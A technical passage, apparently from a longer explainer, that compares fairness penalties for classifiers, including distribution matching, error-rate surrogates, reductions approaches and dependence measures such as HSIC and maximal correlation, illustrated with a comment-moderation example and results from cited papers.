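Rychener and colleagues compared the energy distance with the covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues. They used linear models with both methods and compared all members of each group. They varied the strength of each method, plotted accuracy against the largest gap between groups in positive decisions at any threshold, and measured the area under the curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

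| Dataset | Covariance limit | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.668 | 0.814 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.605 |
| Adult | 0.799 | 0.820 |

The energy distance did better on three of the four datasets, though only the difference on drug use is large. The measure of fairness also favours it, because that measure is the largest gap at any threshold, which depends on the whole distribution. Even by this measure, the covariance limit did better on COMPAS.

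Even if correlation did match both mean and variance, an experiment with photographs suggests that this would not be enough. In *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space*, Chung, Chiu and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on CelebA and applied MMD to the logits separately within each true label, to achieve equalized odds. One of their baselines assumes that each group's logits are normally distributed, so it compares only means and variances.

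In predicting whether raters had labelled a face attractive, with sex as the attribute, the original equalized-odds gap was 23.7 points and accuracy was 82.6%. Matching means and variances reduced the gap only to 18.6, while MMD reduced it to 2.5 and lowered accuracy to 80.8%. With age as the attribute, however, the two penalties left almost the same gap, 11.0 and 11.2, although accuracy was higher with MMD, at 79.1% against 76.4%.

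MMD is also safer than correlation on logits. A Gaussian similarity always lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme logit cannot dominate the penalty. A model that equalizes the group averages by moving five people's scores a long way would barely reduce the MMD penalty.

### Newer penalties

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a penalty based on the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, and published it at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Fairness via Independence* (2026). It uses the same three average similarities as MMD but takes their logarithms:

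$$D_{CS} = \log K_{00} + \log K_{11} - 2\log K_{01}$$

Here $K_{00}$ and $K_{11}$ are the average similarities within the groups, and $K_{01}$ is the average similarity between them. The kernel represents each group as a vector. MMD measures the distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence depends on the angle between them.

For the eight comments, the divergence is 0.24 at a width of 0.5, close to the MMD penalty of 0.22. At a width of 0.1, the divergence is 17.3, while the MMD penalty is 1.50 and cannot exceed 2. Because of its logarithm, the divergence keeps growing as the groups' similarity approaches zero, so training still gets a strong gradient when the kernel is too narrow. That could make the choice of width matter less, but a very large penalty can overwhelm the main loss.

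Liu and colleagues compared several penalties on ten splits of each dataset. They applied the penalties to everyone, not only to people with a particular true label. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Penalty | Adult (sex): accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in true positive rates | COMPAS (race): accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
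| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 67.0 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Average scores | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 | 65.0 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| MMD on hidden layer | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 64.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 | 67.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 65.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The penalty on average scores is the correlation penalty without its scaling. It left a much larger gap in decisions than the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty did on COMPAS, but a slightly smaller one on Adult. Cauchy–Schwarz stands out mainly because it reduced the gap in true positive rates on Adult, while the other penalties increased it.

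That result probably comes with a higher false positive rate for women than for men. Men in Adult are more likely to earn over $50,000, so a model that gives both sexes nearly the same rate of positive predictions and nearly the same true positive rate has to wrongly predict high incomes more often for women. Developers who care about false positives can't assume that this penalty equalises them.

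The comparison is also weak evidence on whether Cauchy–Schwarz is better than the MMD penalty described above. Liu and colleagues list their version of MMD as acting on the network's hidden representations, whereas Prost and colleagues applied it to the scores. The reported results are also inconsistent. In the text, MMD left a gap in decisions of over 14 points, above the 13.2 of an unpenalised model, but the table gives 3.1 for the same case. An independent comparison of the two penalties on the same scores would be more convincing.

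The second new penalty comes from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper by Gimó, Vladimirova and colleagues, *Independence-based Fairness via CvM Regularization*. It uses the Cramér–von Mises coefficient, which measures how much of the variation in decisions the sensitive attribute explains, taking all thresholds together. Adapted from the formula that Tengyao Wang gives, with $s$ as the score, the coefficient is:

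$$\xi = \frac{\int \text{Var}\left(P(s \ge t \mid A)\right) dP_s(t)}{\int \text{Var}\left(\mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}\right) dP_s(t)}$$

The symbol $dP_s(t)$ means that the thresholds are the scores themselves, so a threshold counts more if many comments have that score. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 contributes nothing, because every comment reaches it. At 0.5 and at 0.8, group membership explains a third of the variation in which comments reach the threshold. The coefficient is therefore 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1.

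The idea of using this coefficient for fairness is older. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) describes a related index as an average over all possible thresholds. The coefficient is also almost the same as Chatterjee's correlation, a recent rank-based measure. *A Martingale Approach To Fluctuations of Rank Estimators in Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) shows that the difference between the two estimates shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Ranks jump when two scores swap places, so training needs a smooth version. Gimó and colleagues designed theirs to be differentiable and found that it lowered demographic parity gaps on small and large tabular datasets.

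The coefficient has no kernel width to set, and its fixed scale makes it easier to compare between models. However, it weights each threshold by the number of scores near it. This is a disadvantage in content moderation, where the site's threshold is high and few acceptable comments score near it.

### Computing the penalty in practice

For a batch of 256, MMD involves up to 65,536 pairs of scores, while the correlation involves 256 products. This is easy for computers at ordinary batch sizes, and Liu and colleagues call the extra computation modest. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, so using all 45,222 people in Adult at once would mean about two billion pairs. The Wasserstein distance between single scores requires only sorting, but some approximations are slow. On COMPAS, Rychener and colleagues trained a neural network in 10 seconds with the energy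 distance and in 38 minutes with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed Wasserstein penalty. The two penalties gave similar trade-offs.

Small groups cause a more serious problem. Rychener and colleagues prove that the ordinary formula overestimates the difference on average, because it includes the similarity of each score with itself. Suppose a batch contains 95 people from one group and 5 from the other, their scores come from the same distribution, and two random scores have an average similarity of 0.5. The expected penalty should be zero, but it is:

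$$(1 - 0.5)\left(\frac{1}{95} + \frac{1}{5}\right) \approx 0.105$$

A model can reduce this false signal only by making everyone's scores more alike, which makes the model less accurate. Leaving out each score's comparison with itself and dividing by $m(m-1)$ and $n(n-1)$ instead of $m^2$ and $n^2$ corrects the problem. For the eight comments at a width of 0.5, the corrected penalty is 0.10 instead of 0.22. It can be slightly negative, and it requires at least two people from each group in every batch.

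In the team's experiments on the drug-use data, batch size strongly affected results with the uncorrected penalty but hardly affected those with the corrected one. The correction removes the bias but not the noise, so five people still give a poor estimate of a distribution. Drawing more examples from the small group for each batch reduces both bias and noise.

A large network can also make the penalty ineffective by memorising its training data. If it gives every true negative in the training set a score near zero, the two groups' scores match on those examples but may still differ on new data. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) found that Google's MinDiff method improved fairness in smaller models but was likely to be ineffective in models with enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. One sign of this problem is a penalty close to zero early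 in training combined with a large gap on held-out data. A conditional correlation penalty has the same weakness.

Google's MinDiff library includes an MMD penalty, but the company no longer appears to maintain it. piwheels' *tensorflow-model-remediation* lists version 0.1.7.1, from May 11, 2022, as the last release, and TensorFlow's *Module* page documents the same version. The code repository (TensorFlow, 2020) was last updated in March 2023 and is now archived. The library may still be useful as a reference, but the penalty takes only a few lines of code, so a new project can write its own and include the correction for small batches.

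### When to match distributions

Matching distributions is most useful when a single score feeds several decisions. A comment site might send comments scoring above 0.4 to a moderator, hide those above 0.6 and remove those above 0.8. Matching the score distributions of acceptable comments across groups equalises the false positive rates at all three thresholds, and the rates stay equal if the site later changes a threshold. Matching is also useful when a company passes its scores to other firms that choose their own cutoffs, or to another model that uses them as inputs.

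In practice, training reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it, and even a small remaining difference can matter at a high threshold. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with slightly different spreads, one group's false positive rate at 0.8 was almost four times the other's. With a kernel width of 0.2, the MMD penalty for this difference is only about 0.01, roughly the same as for a shift of 0.04 in one group's average. A developer should check the error rates at each threshold in use, even when the penalty is small.

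If the site uses only one threshold, matching distributions can reduce accuracy for no benefit. Suppose all acceptable comments in group 0 score 0.3, while half of those in group 1 score 0.1 and half score 0.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the site removes none of them. The correlation between score and group is zero, but a distribution-matching penalty still pushes the model to change these scores.

Forcing the distributions to match can also make predictions arbitrary. Rychener and colleagues give an example in which an employer predicts the skill of junior and senior job candidates to set their salaries. Skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. A junior candidate's skill equals their college grade, but a senior candidate's depends on work experience, which the employer has not recorded. The most accurate model predicts each junior candidate's grade and 0.5 for every senior candidate.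 The average prediction is the same for both groups, so a correlation penalty does not change this model.

A strict requirement to match distributions prevents a model from giving all senior candidates the same score while the other group's scores vary. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate model that meets the requirement uses grades to give both groups scores from 0.25 to 0.75, even though a senior candidate's grade has no relation to their skill. This raises the average squared error by half, and luck determines which senior candidates get high pay. When a model has much better information about one group than the other, the developer should consider collecting better data before trying to match the distributions.

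## Penalising gaps in error rates directly

As an earlier example showed, the correlation can be high even when two groups have the same false positive rate. An error-rate penalty leaves such a model alone, while the other two kinds of penalty would change it. Suppose a batch contains eight acceptable comments, and the site removes everything that scores above 0.6:

| Group | Scores | Average | Wrongly removed |
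|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6 | 25% |

The average scores differ by 0.3, and the correlation between score and group is 0.48, but there is no gap in wrongful removals to correct.

### Replacing the threshold with a sigmoid

Gradient-based training cannot use the false positive rate itself. Like a selection rate, it changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero everywhere else.

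The usual remedy is to replace each decision with a steep sigmoid centred on the threshold $t$. For the $n_a$ true negatives in group $a$, the smooth false positive rate is:

$$\widetilde{\text{FPR}}_a = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-t)/w}}$$

The width $w$ sets how sharply the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1. With a width of 0.05, a comment scoring 0.9 counts as 0.998 of a removal, one scoring 0.5 as 0.119, and one scoring 0.1 as almost nothing. The smooth rates are 0.25 in group 0 and 0.34 in group 1, a gap of 0.09. The real gap is zero, and a narrower sigmoid gets closer to it:

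| Width | Measured gap | Slope at a score of 0.5 | Slope at a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.000015 |

The last column shows the drawback of a narrow sigmoid. The slope is how fast the smooth decision changes with the score, and it is almost zero away from the threshold. Suppose all of group 0's comments scored 0.1, while two of group 1's scored 0.1 and two scored 0.9. The real gap would be 50 percentage points. A sigmoid of width 0.02 would measure that gap correctly but provide almost no gradient for closing it, so only the main loss would push the two high scores down.

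Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) describe the same trade-off in *FAIRRET*, a framework and software package for fairness penalties. A developer could start with a wide sigmoid and narrow it during training. Either way, the developer should compare the finished models by their real error rates.

### Penalties that compare average scores

Several methods for equalising error rates compare average scores among people with the same true label instead of using a steep sigmoid. They are therefore closely related to the conditional correlation penalty, and their results are as much evidence about that penalty as about error rates.

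One of them is the penalty that Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, added to logistic regression. If $d_i$ is a person's signed distance from the decision boundary, the penalty for false positives is the absolute or squared difference between the groups' average distances among true negatives:

$$\left|\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\substack{y_i=0\\a_i=0}} d_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\substack{y_i=0\\a_i=1}} d_i\;\right|$$

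A matching term for true positives deals with false negatives. Both terms are convex, so training is easy. On the COMPAS records of 5,278 defendants, with race as the attribute, the results were as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in false negative rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 67.2% | 20 points | 30 points |
| Squared penalty of Bechavod and Ligett | 66.1% | 2 points | 3 points |
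| Covariance method of Zafar and colleagues | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Separate thresholds (Hardt and colleagues) | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

The figures for the two older methods come from Zafar's team, who had tuned them on the test data. That should have favoured the older methods, so the penalty's advantage over the covariance method is fairly convincing. The penalty left a gap of 3 points in false negative rates, compared with 11 for the covariance method. Separate thresholds left an even smaller gap, but with lower accuracy. The penalty reduced accuracy more on Adult, where the absolute version cut the gap in false negative rates from 39 points to 4 but lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 77.6%. That loss is about half of the unpenalised model's lead over one that predicts a low income for everyone.

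One likely reason the penalty on averages worked so well on error rates is how Bechavod and Ligett chose its weight. They trained a model at each of many weights, then picked the one with the best combination of high accuracy and small gaps in actual error rates on the training data, so a weight that equalised only the averages would not have been chosen. Their classifier also took the sensitive attribute as an input, so it could offset a group difference directly. Results are likely to be somewhat worse for developers who cannot use the attribute when making decisions.

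In *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors*, Hänel, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to image models. For each batch, they estimate the average predicted probability of each answer for every combination of true label and group. Their penalty for equalized odds adds up the squared differences between each group's averages and the averages for everyone with the same true label. With two labels and two groups, they need to estimate only eight group averages per batch.

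They trained a network to recognise smiles in the CelebA photographs, with sex as the attribute, then continued training with the penalty. The sum of squares fell from 0.00489 to 0.00018, while accuracy stayed at 90.2%. The sum has eight terms, so a typical difference fell from about 2.5 percentage points to 0.5.

However, the experiment used the same probabilities for training and evaluation, so it does not show how much the gap in actual decisions fell. Hänel and colleagues point out that a model can lower measures based on probabilities without changing any decision, by moving every probability closer to 0.5. The main loss discourages this, just as it discourages a model from shrinking its covariance.

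Their results on skin cancer were worse. The dataset has over 33,000 images of skin lesions, only a small fraction of them malignant, and the attribute was again sex. Both equalized-odds penalties increased the measure they were meant to reduce, in one case from 0.062 to 0.085. The model got better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones, but the extra training may partly explain this. Few batches can have contained enough malignant lesions from both sexes for a good estimate, which plausibly explains the failure.

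Buyl and colleagues also use average probabilities by default. They treat each decision as a random draw, so a comment with a score of 0.3 has a 30% chance of removal, and the average probability equals the expected removal rate. They warn that real systems may instead apply a hard threshold, in which case this equality no longer holds and a steeper surrogate may be necessary.

### Setting the weights from real error rates

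A developer can measure the real false positive rate at any time, even though it has no useful gradient. Two methods use these measurements to set the strength of the penalty on each kind of mistake.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the problem into a series of ordinary classification problems with weighted examples. A simplified version for the comment site shows why this is possible. The site has 2,000 comments, of which 900 are acceptable in group 0 and 800 in group 1. Suppose group 1 has the higher false positive rate, and the developer adds λ times the gap to the overall error rate. One more wrongful removal in group 1 raises the error rate by 1/2,000 and the gap by 1/800. One more in group 0 raises the error rate by the same amount but lowers the gap by 1/900. Relative to an ordinary mistake, the costs are therefore:

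$$\text{group 1: } 1+\frac{2000\,\lambda}{800}, \qquad \text{group 0: } 1-\frac{2000\,\lambda}{900}$$

When λ is 0.1, these weights are 1.25 and 0.78. If λ exceeds 0.45, the second weight is negative, and the method relabels group 0's acceptable comments as abusive. Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train on the data without any fairness-specific changes. The method then measures the real gap, adjusts λ and trains again. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each decision.

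Agarwal and colleagues prove that this mixture has nearly the lowest error rate possible under the fairness limits. The proof assumes that the learning algorithm minimises the weighted number of mistakes. In practice they used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth loss instead. The method therefore still uses a surrogate, but in the learner rather than in the fairness term.

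In tests on Adult, COMPAS, law school records and the Dutch census, the method matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Adjusting thresholds after training also brought the gaps close to zero, but sometimes with more errors. In most cases the gap could be reduced greatly with little loss of accuracy, though errors rose noticeably on the Dutch data. The models in these tests had the sensitive attribute as an input, which the method does not require, so the results are weaker evidence about systems that must make decisions without it.

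Random decisions are hard to defend to the people affected, since two identical comments could get different treatment. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which trains a model for each set of weights in a grid and keeps the best one. It performed about as well as the randomized version on test data. But with four groups, equalized odds needs a six-dimensional grid, which takes too much computation.

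This version is still available in the standard AIF360 toolkit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, documents it in release 0.6.1 and notes that two groups can differ by up to twice the violation limit the developer sets. The method compares each group with the overall rate, so one group can be above that rate by the full limit while the other is below it by the same amount.

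For models trained by gradient descent, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, combine a smooth surrogate with the real constraint. Their method alternates between two updates:

1. It adjusts the model to lower the main loss plus a weighted surrogate for each constraint.
2. It measures the real rates, raises the weight of any constraint that the model violates, and lowers the weight of those it satisfies.

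Only the first update needs a gradient, so only it uses the surrogate. The second update uses the actual gap, so it reduces the penalty when that gap is within the limit, even if the surrogate exaggerates it.

They trained linear models on the Adult dataset with one constraint each for women, men, Black people and white people. Each constraint required the share of high earners in that group whom the model correctly identified to be at least 95% of the share for all high earners. As the surrogate, they used the hinge function, which is never smaller than the actual number of mistakes. The table gives the ratio of the group's share to the overall share on test data, for the two groups where it was lowest without constraints.

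| Training | Error rate | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Surrogate for both updates | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Surrogate for the gradient only | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Using the surrogate throughout overshot the target and made the model less accurate. With real measurements, the ratios came very close to 95% and errors did not increase. The ratios fell just short on test data because the model had met the limit exactly in training. The theory guarantees only that the result is about as accurate as the best model that satisfies the stricter surrogate constraints, so the evidence for the advantage of real measurements is experimental.

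This method also yields a random mixture, but with four constraints it needs at most five models, and on Adult it used three. In a longer companion paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Jiang and colleagues explain why they prefer limits to penalties with fixed weights. A limit such as 80% recall in one country means the same thing however many other limits the model has, whereas the weights of several penalties can interact unpredictably.

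### Why predictive parity is harder

These methods do not fit predictive parity, which requires that the same share of removed comments be abusive in every group. On the comment site, 80 of the 125 removals in group 0 are abusive (64%), as are 160 of the 240 in group 1 (67%). The difficulty is that the denominator, the number of removals, changes with the model during training, unlike the number of acceptable comments, which is the denominator of the false positive rate.

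Averaging two models that satisfy predictive parity can produce one that does not. Suppose one model removes 10 comments from group 0 and 100 from group 1, and 90% of the removals in each group are abusive. Another removes 100 from group 0 and 10 from group 1, and 50% are abusive in each. If the site uses each model half the time, 54% of group 0's removals are abusive and 86% of group 1's. By contrast, mixing two models that each have equal false positive rates across groups always gives equal rates. The method of Agarwal and colleagues depends on that property, so it cannot handle predictive parity.

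Buyl and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing a target at each step. They require every group's share of correct removals to match the current overall share, which makes the condition linear. The target changes as the model does, and they have no proof that the procedure converges.

Experiments compared two main penalties on neural networks trained on four datasets, with ten random splits of each. One penalty grows with the largest relative difference between a group's rate and the overall rate. The other measures how far the scores would have to move to reach the nearest set of fair scores. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, both penalties reduced the differences between groups with little loss of predictive performance, and the second did better.

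No method worked well for predictive parity or for a criterion that compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives. The first penalty never increased the differences, but the second usually worsened both fairness and prediction. Overfitting was part of the cause, since the first penalty reduced the differences more consistently on training data than on test data.

### Why equal error rates are hard to learn

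Adjusting thresholds after training can fail badly. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. Suppose half of all people have a positive label, group membership matches the label 90% of the time, and one other feature matches it 80% of the time, independently of group once the label is known. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses only group membership. It is wrong 10% of the time, but its false positive rates for the two groups are 0% and 100%. Since its decisions contain no information beyond group membership, a later correction that equalises the error rates can only make the decisions constant or random, which raises the overall error rate to 50%. A model that used the other feature instead would have equal error rates across groups and be wrong only 20% of the time. When Bechavod and Ligett simulated this case, training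 with enough weight on their penalty produced that model.

The example works only because the first model discarded the useful feature. If it had produced accurate probabilities from both features, separate thresholds for the two groups would have recovered the better classifier. The argument for acting during training is therefore strongest when the original model is simple or outputs only decisions.

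But Woodworth and colleagues also prove that training for equal error rates can be intractable. In the worst case, a learner needs exponential time to nearly match the loss of the best linear classifier that satisfies equalized odds while keeping its own error-rate gaps below 12.5 percentage points. The proof relies on the standard assumption that no fast algorithm can certify that a random system of parity equations has no good solution.

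The proof starts from a learning problem in which some linear rule is right more than 90% of the time, but it is believed that no fast algorithm can find a rule that does much better than guessing. The researchers make these examples group 1 and add an invented group 0 with only two kinds of people, who are easy to classify. A learner with a low loss has to be accurate on group 0. If its error rates are equal across groups, it must also be accurate on group 1, which would solve the hard problem.

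Real data may not resemble this construction, and the experiments above found small gaps on several datasets. But the theorem explains why every practical method relies on a surrogate or an idealised learner, and why none is guaranteed to succeed on all data.

Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker condition that a computer can satisfy efficiently. They call it equalized correlations, and it involves only variances and covariances (second moments). With $s$ as the score:

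$$\text{Cov}(s,A)\,\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Cov}(s,Y)\,\text{Cov}(Y,A)$$

The score may be correlated with the group, but only to the extent explained by their shared relationship with the true label. For a linear model, this condition is a single linear equation in the weights, so training remains convex. If the features, attribute and label are jointly Gaussian, a linear model satisfies the condition exactly when it satisfies equalized odds.

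A yes-or-no label is never Gaussian, and in that case the condition has a loophole. It is equivalent to:

$$P(Y=0)\,\text{Cov}(s,A \mid Y=0) + P(Y=1)\,\text{Cov}(s,A \mid Y=1) = 0$$

The two terms can cancel. On the comment site, this would happen if group 1's acceptable comments scored 0.05 higher on average than group 0's and its abusive comments scored about 0.32 lower. Requiring the covariance to be zero within each label prevents this cancellation. Woodworth and colleagues mention this requirement only briefly, noting that it is weaker than equalized odds but generally stronger than their own condition.

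A conditional correlation penalty applied to both labels aims for that intermediate condition. The principled argument for the penalty is that exact equality of error rates is intractable in general, while zero covariance within each label is necessary for equality and easy to impose on a linear model. The argument is weaker for neural networks, whose training is already not convex, and meeting the condition does not guarantee equal error rates.

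### When to penalise error rates

An error-rate penalty fits best when the site uses one fixed threshold, trusts its labels, and defines harm as wrongful removal. It then targets only the differences that affect people, not harmless ones such as those in the opening example.

In the same example, both groups lose 25% of their acceptable comments at a threshold of 0.6. If the site lowers the threshold to 0.4, group 0 still loses 25%, but group 1 loses all of its comments. The gap measured with a sigmoid of width 0.02 centred on 0.6 does not reveal this risk, but the correlation of 0.48 does. A site that adjusts its threshold every week to suit its moderators' workload should penalise the gap at several thresholds or match the distributions.

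Rare combinations of group and label are a problem even with a fixed threshold. Suppose a group writes 5% of comments and 10% of those are abusive. A random batch of 256 contains on average 1.3 abusive comments from that group, and 28% of batches contain none, so a penalty on false negative rates has very little data for the group in each batch. Sampling these comments separately for each batch helps, but it doesn't add any to the dataset. In the bounds of Agarwal and colleagues, the uncertainty in a group's rate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples with that group and label, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

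Woodworth and colleagues show that the gap in error rates on new data can grow with the complexity of the model, even if training kept it small. They recommend holding back part of the data and using it to correct the model's decisions after training. The final gap then does not depend on the model's complexity, but the correction requires knowing the sensitive attribute when each decision is made.

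Biased labels can also hide a gap in error rates, as in the earlier example of arrest records. If raters misread group 1's dialect and mark some of its acceptable comments as abusive, removing those comments does not count as an error. Correlation and distribution-matching penalties have the same weakness when they compare only comments with the same recorded label. Before relying on any of these penalties, the site could ask raters who know the dialect to relabel a sample.

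## Attributes that are continuous, many-valued or not recorded

The penalties described so far mostly compare two groups. Age and income are continuous, so a developer who wants to match distributions or error rates has to create groups, for example by splitting borrowers at ages 30 and 50. These cutoffs are arbitrary, and they put a 29-year-old in the same group as an 18-year-old but not a 31-year-old. Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair Bubble Sort* that grouping also discards the order of the ages.

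A correlation penalty can use age without dividing people into groups. The formula stays the same, with each person's age in place of 0 or 1. The first term of its gradient pushes each score in proportion to how far that person's age is from the average. This works less well for income, because a few very large values can dominate. If the average income is $50,000, someone who earns $5,050,000 gets 500 times the push of someone who earns $60,000. Using the logarithm of income, or each person's rank, reduces the problem.

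### Bounding the correlation in linear regression

Linear regression makes it possible to limit the correlation exactly. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use a method related to one that Komiyama and colleagues proposed in 2018:

1. Regress each feature on the sensitive attribute and keep the residual, the part that the attribute does not linearly explain.
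2. Predict the outcome from the attribute and the residuals together.
3. Require the attribute to explain at most a share ε of the variance in the predictions.

With a single attribute, this share is the squared correlation, so an ε of 0.05 allows a correlation of up to 0.22.

Lin and Booth treat this as a quadratic programming problem, but it also has an explicit solution. The residuals are uncorrelated with the attribute, so each prediction is the sum of two uncorrelated parts. In the ordinary regression, let $V_A$ be the variance of the part that comes from the attribute and $V_U$ the variance of the part that comes from the residuals. If the ordinary regression breaks the limit, the best permitted model multiplies the first part by $s$ and the second by $t$:

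$$k=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon V_U}{(1-\varepsilon)V_A}}, \qquad t=\frac{V_U+kV_A}{V_U+k^2V_A}, \qquad s=kt$$

Suppose age accounts for 20% of the variance in a bank's predictions and the bank allows 5%. Then $s$ is 0.49 and $t$ is 1.06, so the new model halves the effect of age and slightly increases the effect of everything else.

The bank must know or estimate each applicant's age to compute the residuals, so this method does not suit a system that cannot use the attribute when it makes decisions. The method can also remove much of the features' predictive power. In one of Lin and Booth's simulations, the original features explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, mostly because one of them differed greatly between two groups. Once they removed the group difference, the features explained only 13%.

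### Dependence that correlation misses

Suppose a bank has equal numbers of borrowers aged 20, 50 and 80, and their scores are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The correlation between score and age is zero, because the score falls between 20 and 50 and rises by the same amount between 50 and 80. If the bank refuses borrowers who score above 0.5, it refuses everyone aged 20 or 80 and nobody aged 50.

Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, built a similar example around a fictional home insurance policy. The cost depended on the size of the home, which varied with the policyholder's age along a curve, so that size and age had zero correlation. An ordinary neural network trained to predict the cost gave prices that clearly varied with age but had a correlation with it close to zero.

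A simple fix is to add a second penalty, on the correlation between the score and the squared distance from the average age. For the three ages, the squared distances are 900, 0 and 900, which correlate perfectly with the scores. The second penalty detects a U-shape, but it can miss a more complicated pattern.

### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation extends this idea to every possible transformation. It is the largest Pearson correlation obtainable by transforming both variables:

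$$\rho_{\max}(s,A)=\sup_{f,g}\; \text{corr}\big(f(s),\,g(A)\big)$$

It lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only when the two variables are independent. For the bank, it is 1 because the squared distance from the average age determines the score.

When both variables take only a few values, the calculation is exact. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019), in *Rényi Fair Inference*, use a 1975 theorem by Witsenhausen. For each combination of a decision $i$ and an attribute value $j$, the developer computes

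$$q_{ij}=\frac{P(\hat Y=i,\,A=j)}{\sqrt{P(\hat Y=i)\,P(A=j)}}$$

and arranges the results in a matrix. The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1, and the second largest is the maximal correlation. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions.)

Suppose the bank refuses 40% of the borrowers aged 20, 10% of those aged 50 and 40% of those aged 80. The matrix is:

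| | Age 20 | Age 50 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.422 | 0.105 | 0.422 |
| Accepted | 0.414 | 0.621 | 0.414 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0.31, so the maximal correlation is 0.31, while the Pearson correlation between refusal and age is zero.

If both variables have only two values, maximal correlation equals the absolute Pearson correlation. Any transformation of a two-valued variable only relabels its values, which can change the sign of the correlation but not its size. A developer who compares yes-or-no decisions between two groups therefore gains nothing from using maximal correlation. The gain can be large for scores. In the earlier example of eight acceptable comments, where one group scored 0.5 and the other 0.2 or 0.8, the Pearson correlation is zero but the maximal correlation is 1, because the group can be determined from the score.

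### Attributes with several categories

Race has several categories with no natural order, so a correlation between scores and category numbers is meaningless. Suppose three equally large groups have average scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. If the developer numbers them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is zero. Swapping the numbers of the last two groups makes the correlation negative, although no score has changed.

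One alternative is a separate correlation penalty for each group against everyone else, as Google did with two groups. Another is to penalise the share of the variance in the scores that group membership explains:

$$R^2=\frac{\sum_k p_k\,(m_k-m)^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

Here $p_k$ is a group's share of the data, $m_k$ is its average score, $m$ is the overall average and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of all the scores. The result is zero only when all the group averages are equal. With two groups, it equals the squared correlation. For yes-or-no decisions, it equals the squared maximal correlation, which is 0.095 in the refusal example.

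For classification, Lin and Booth penalise the square root of the sum of the squared covariances between the scores and membership of each group. As in the two-group case, this penalty does little for the smallest groups, because each covariance is the difference between the group's average score and the overall average, multiplied by the group's share of the data.

Developers can handle two attributes together by treating each combination of values as a category, as Baharlouei and colleagues suggest. Sex and a two-valued marital status give four categories. Each added attribute multiplies the number of categories, and some soon have too few people for a reliable average.

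### HSIC and distance correlation

HSIC tests whether people with similar ages also tend to have similar scores. It uses one kernel to measure similarity in age and another to measure similarity in score. For a batch of $n$ people, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity in age, $k_{ij}$, and the similarity in score, $l_{ij}$, for every pair of people.
2. Centre the age similarities, by subtracting the averages of row $i$ and column $j$ from each $k_{ij}$ and adding back the overall average. This gives $\tilde k_{ij}$.
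3. Multiply each centred age similarity by the matching score similarity and average the products:

$$\text{HSIC}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\tilde k_{ij}\,l_{ij}$$

HSIC is 0.048 for the borrowers aged 20, 50 and 80, with Gaussian kernels of width 30 years for age and 0.6 for score. That number is hard to interpret because it depends on the kernels. Ferrara and colleagues divide HSIC by the geometric mean of each variable's HSIC with itself, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The result here is 0.46.

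Distance correlation follows almost the same steps but uses plain distances between people instead of kernel similarities, so it has no kernel width to choose. It also lies between 0 and 1 after similar scaling and a square root.

| Measure of dependence between score and age | Value for the three ages |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0 |
| Normalised HSIC | 0.46 |
| Distance correlation | 0.56 |
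| Maximal correlation | 1 |

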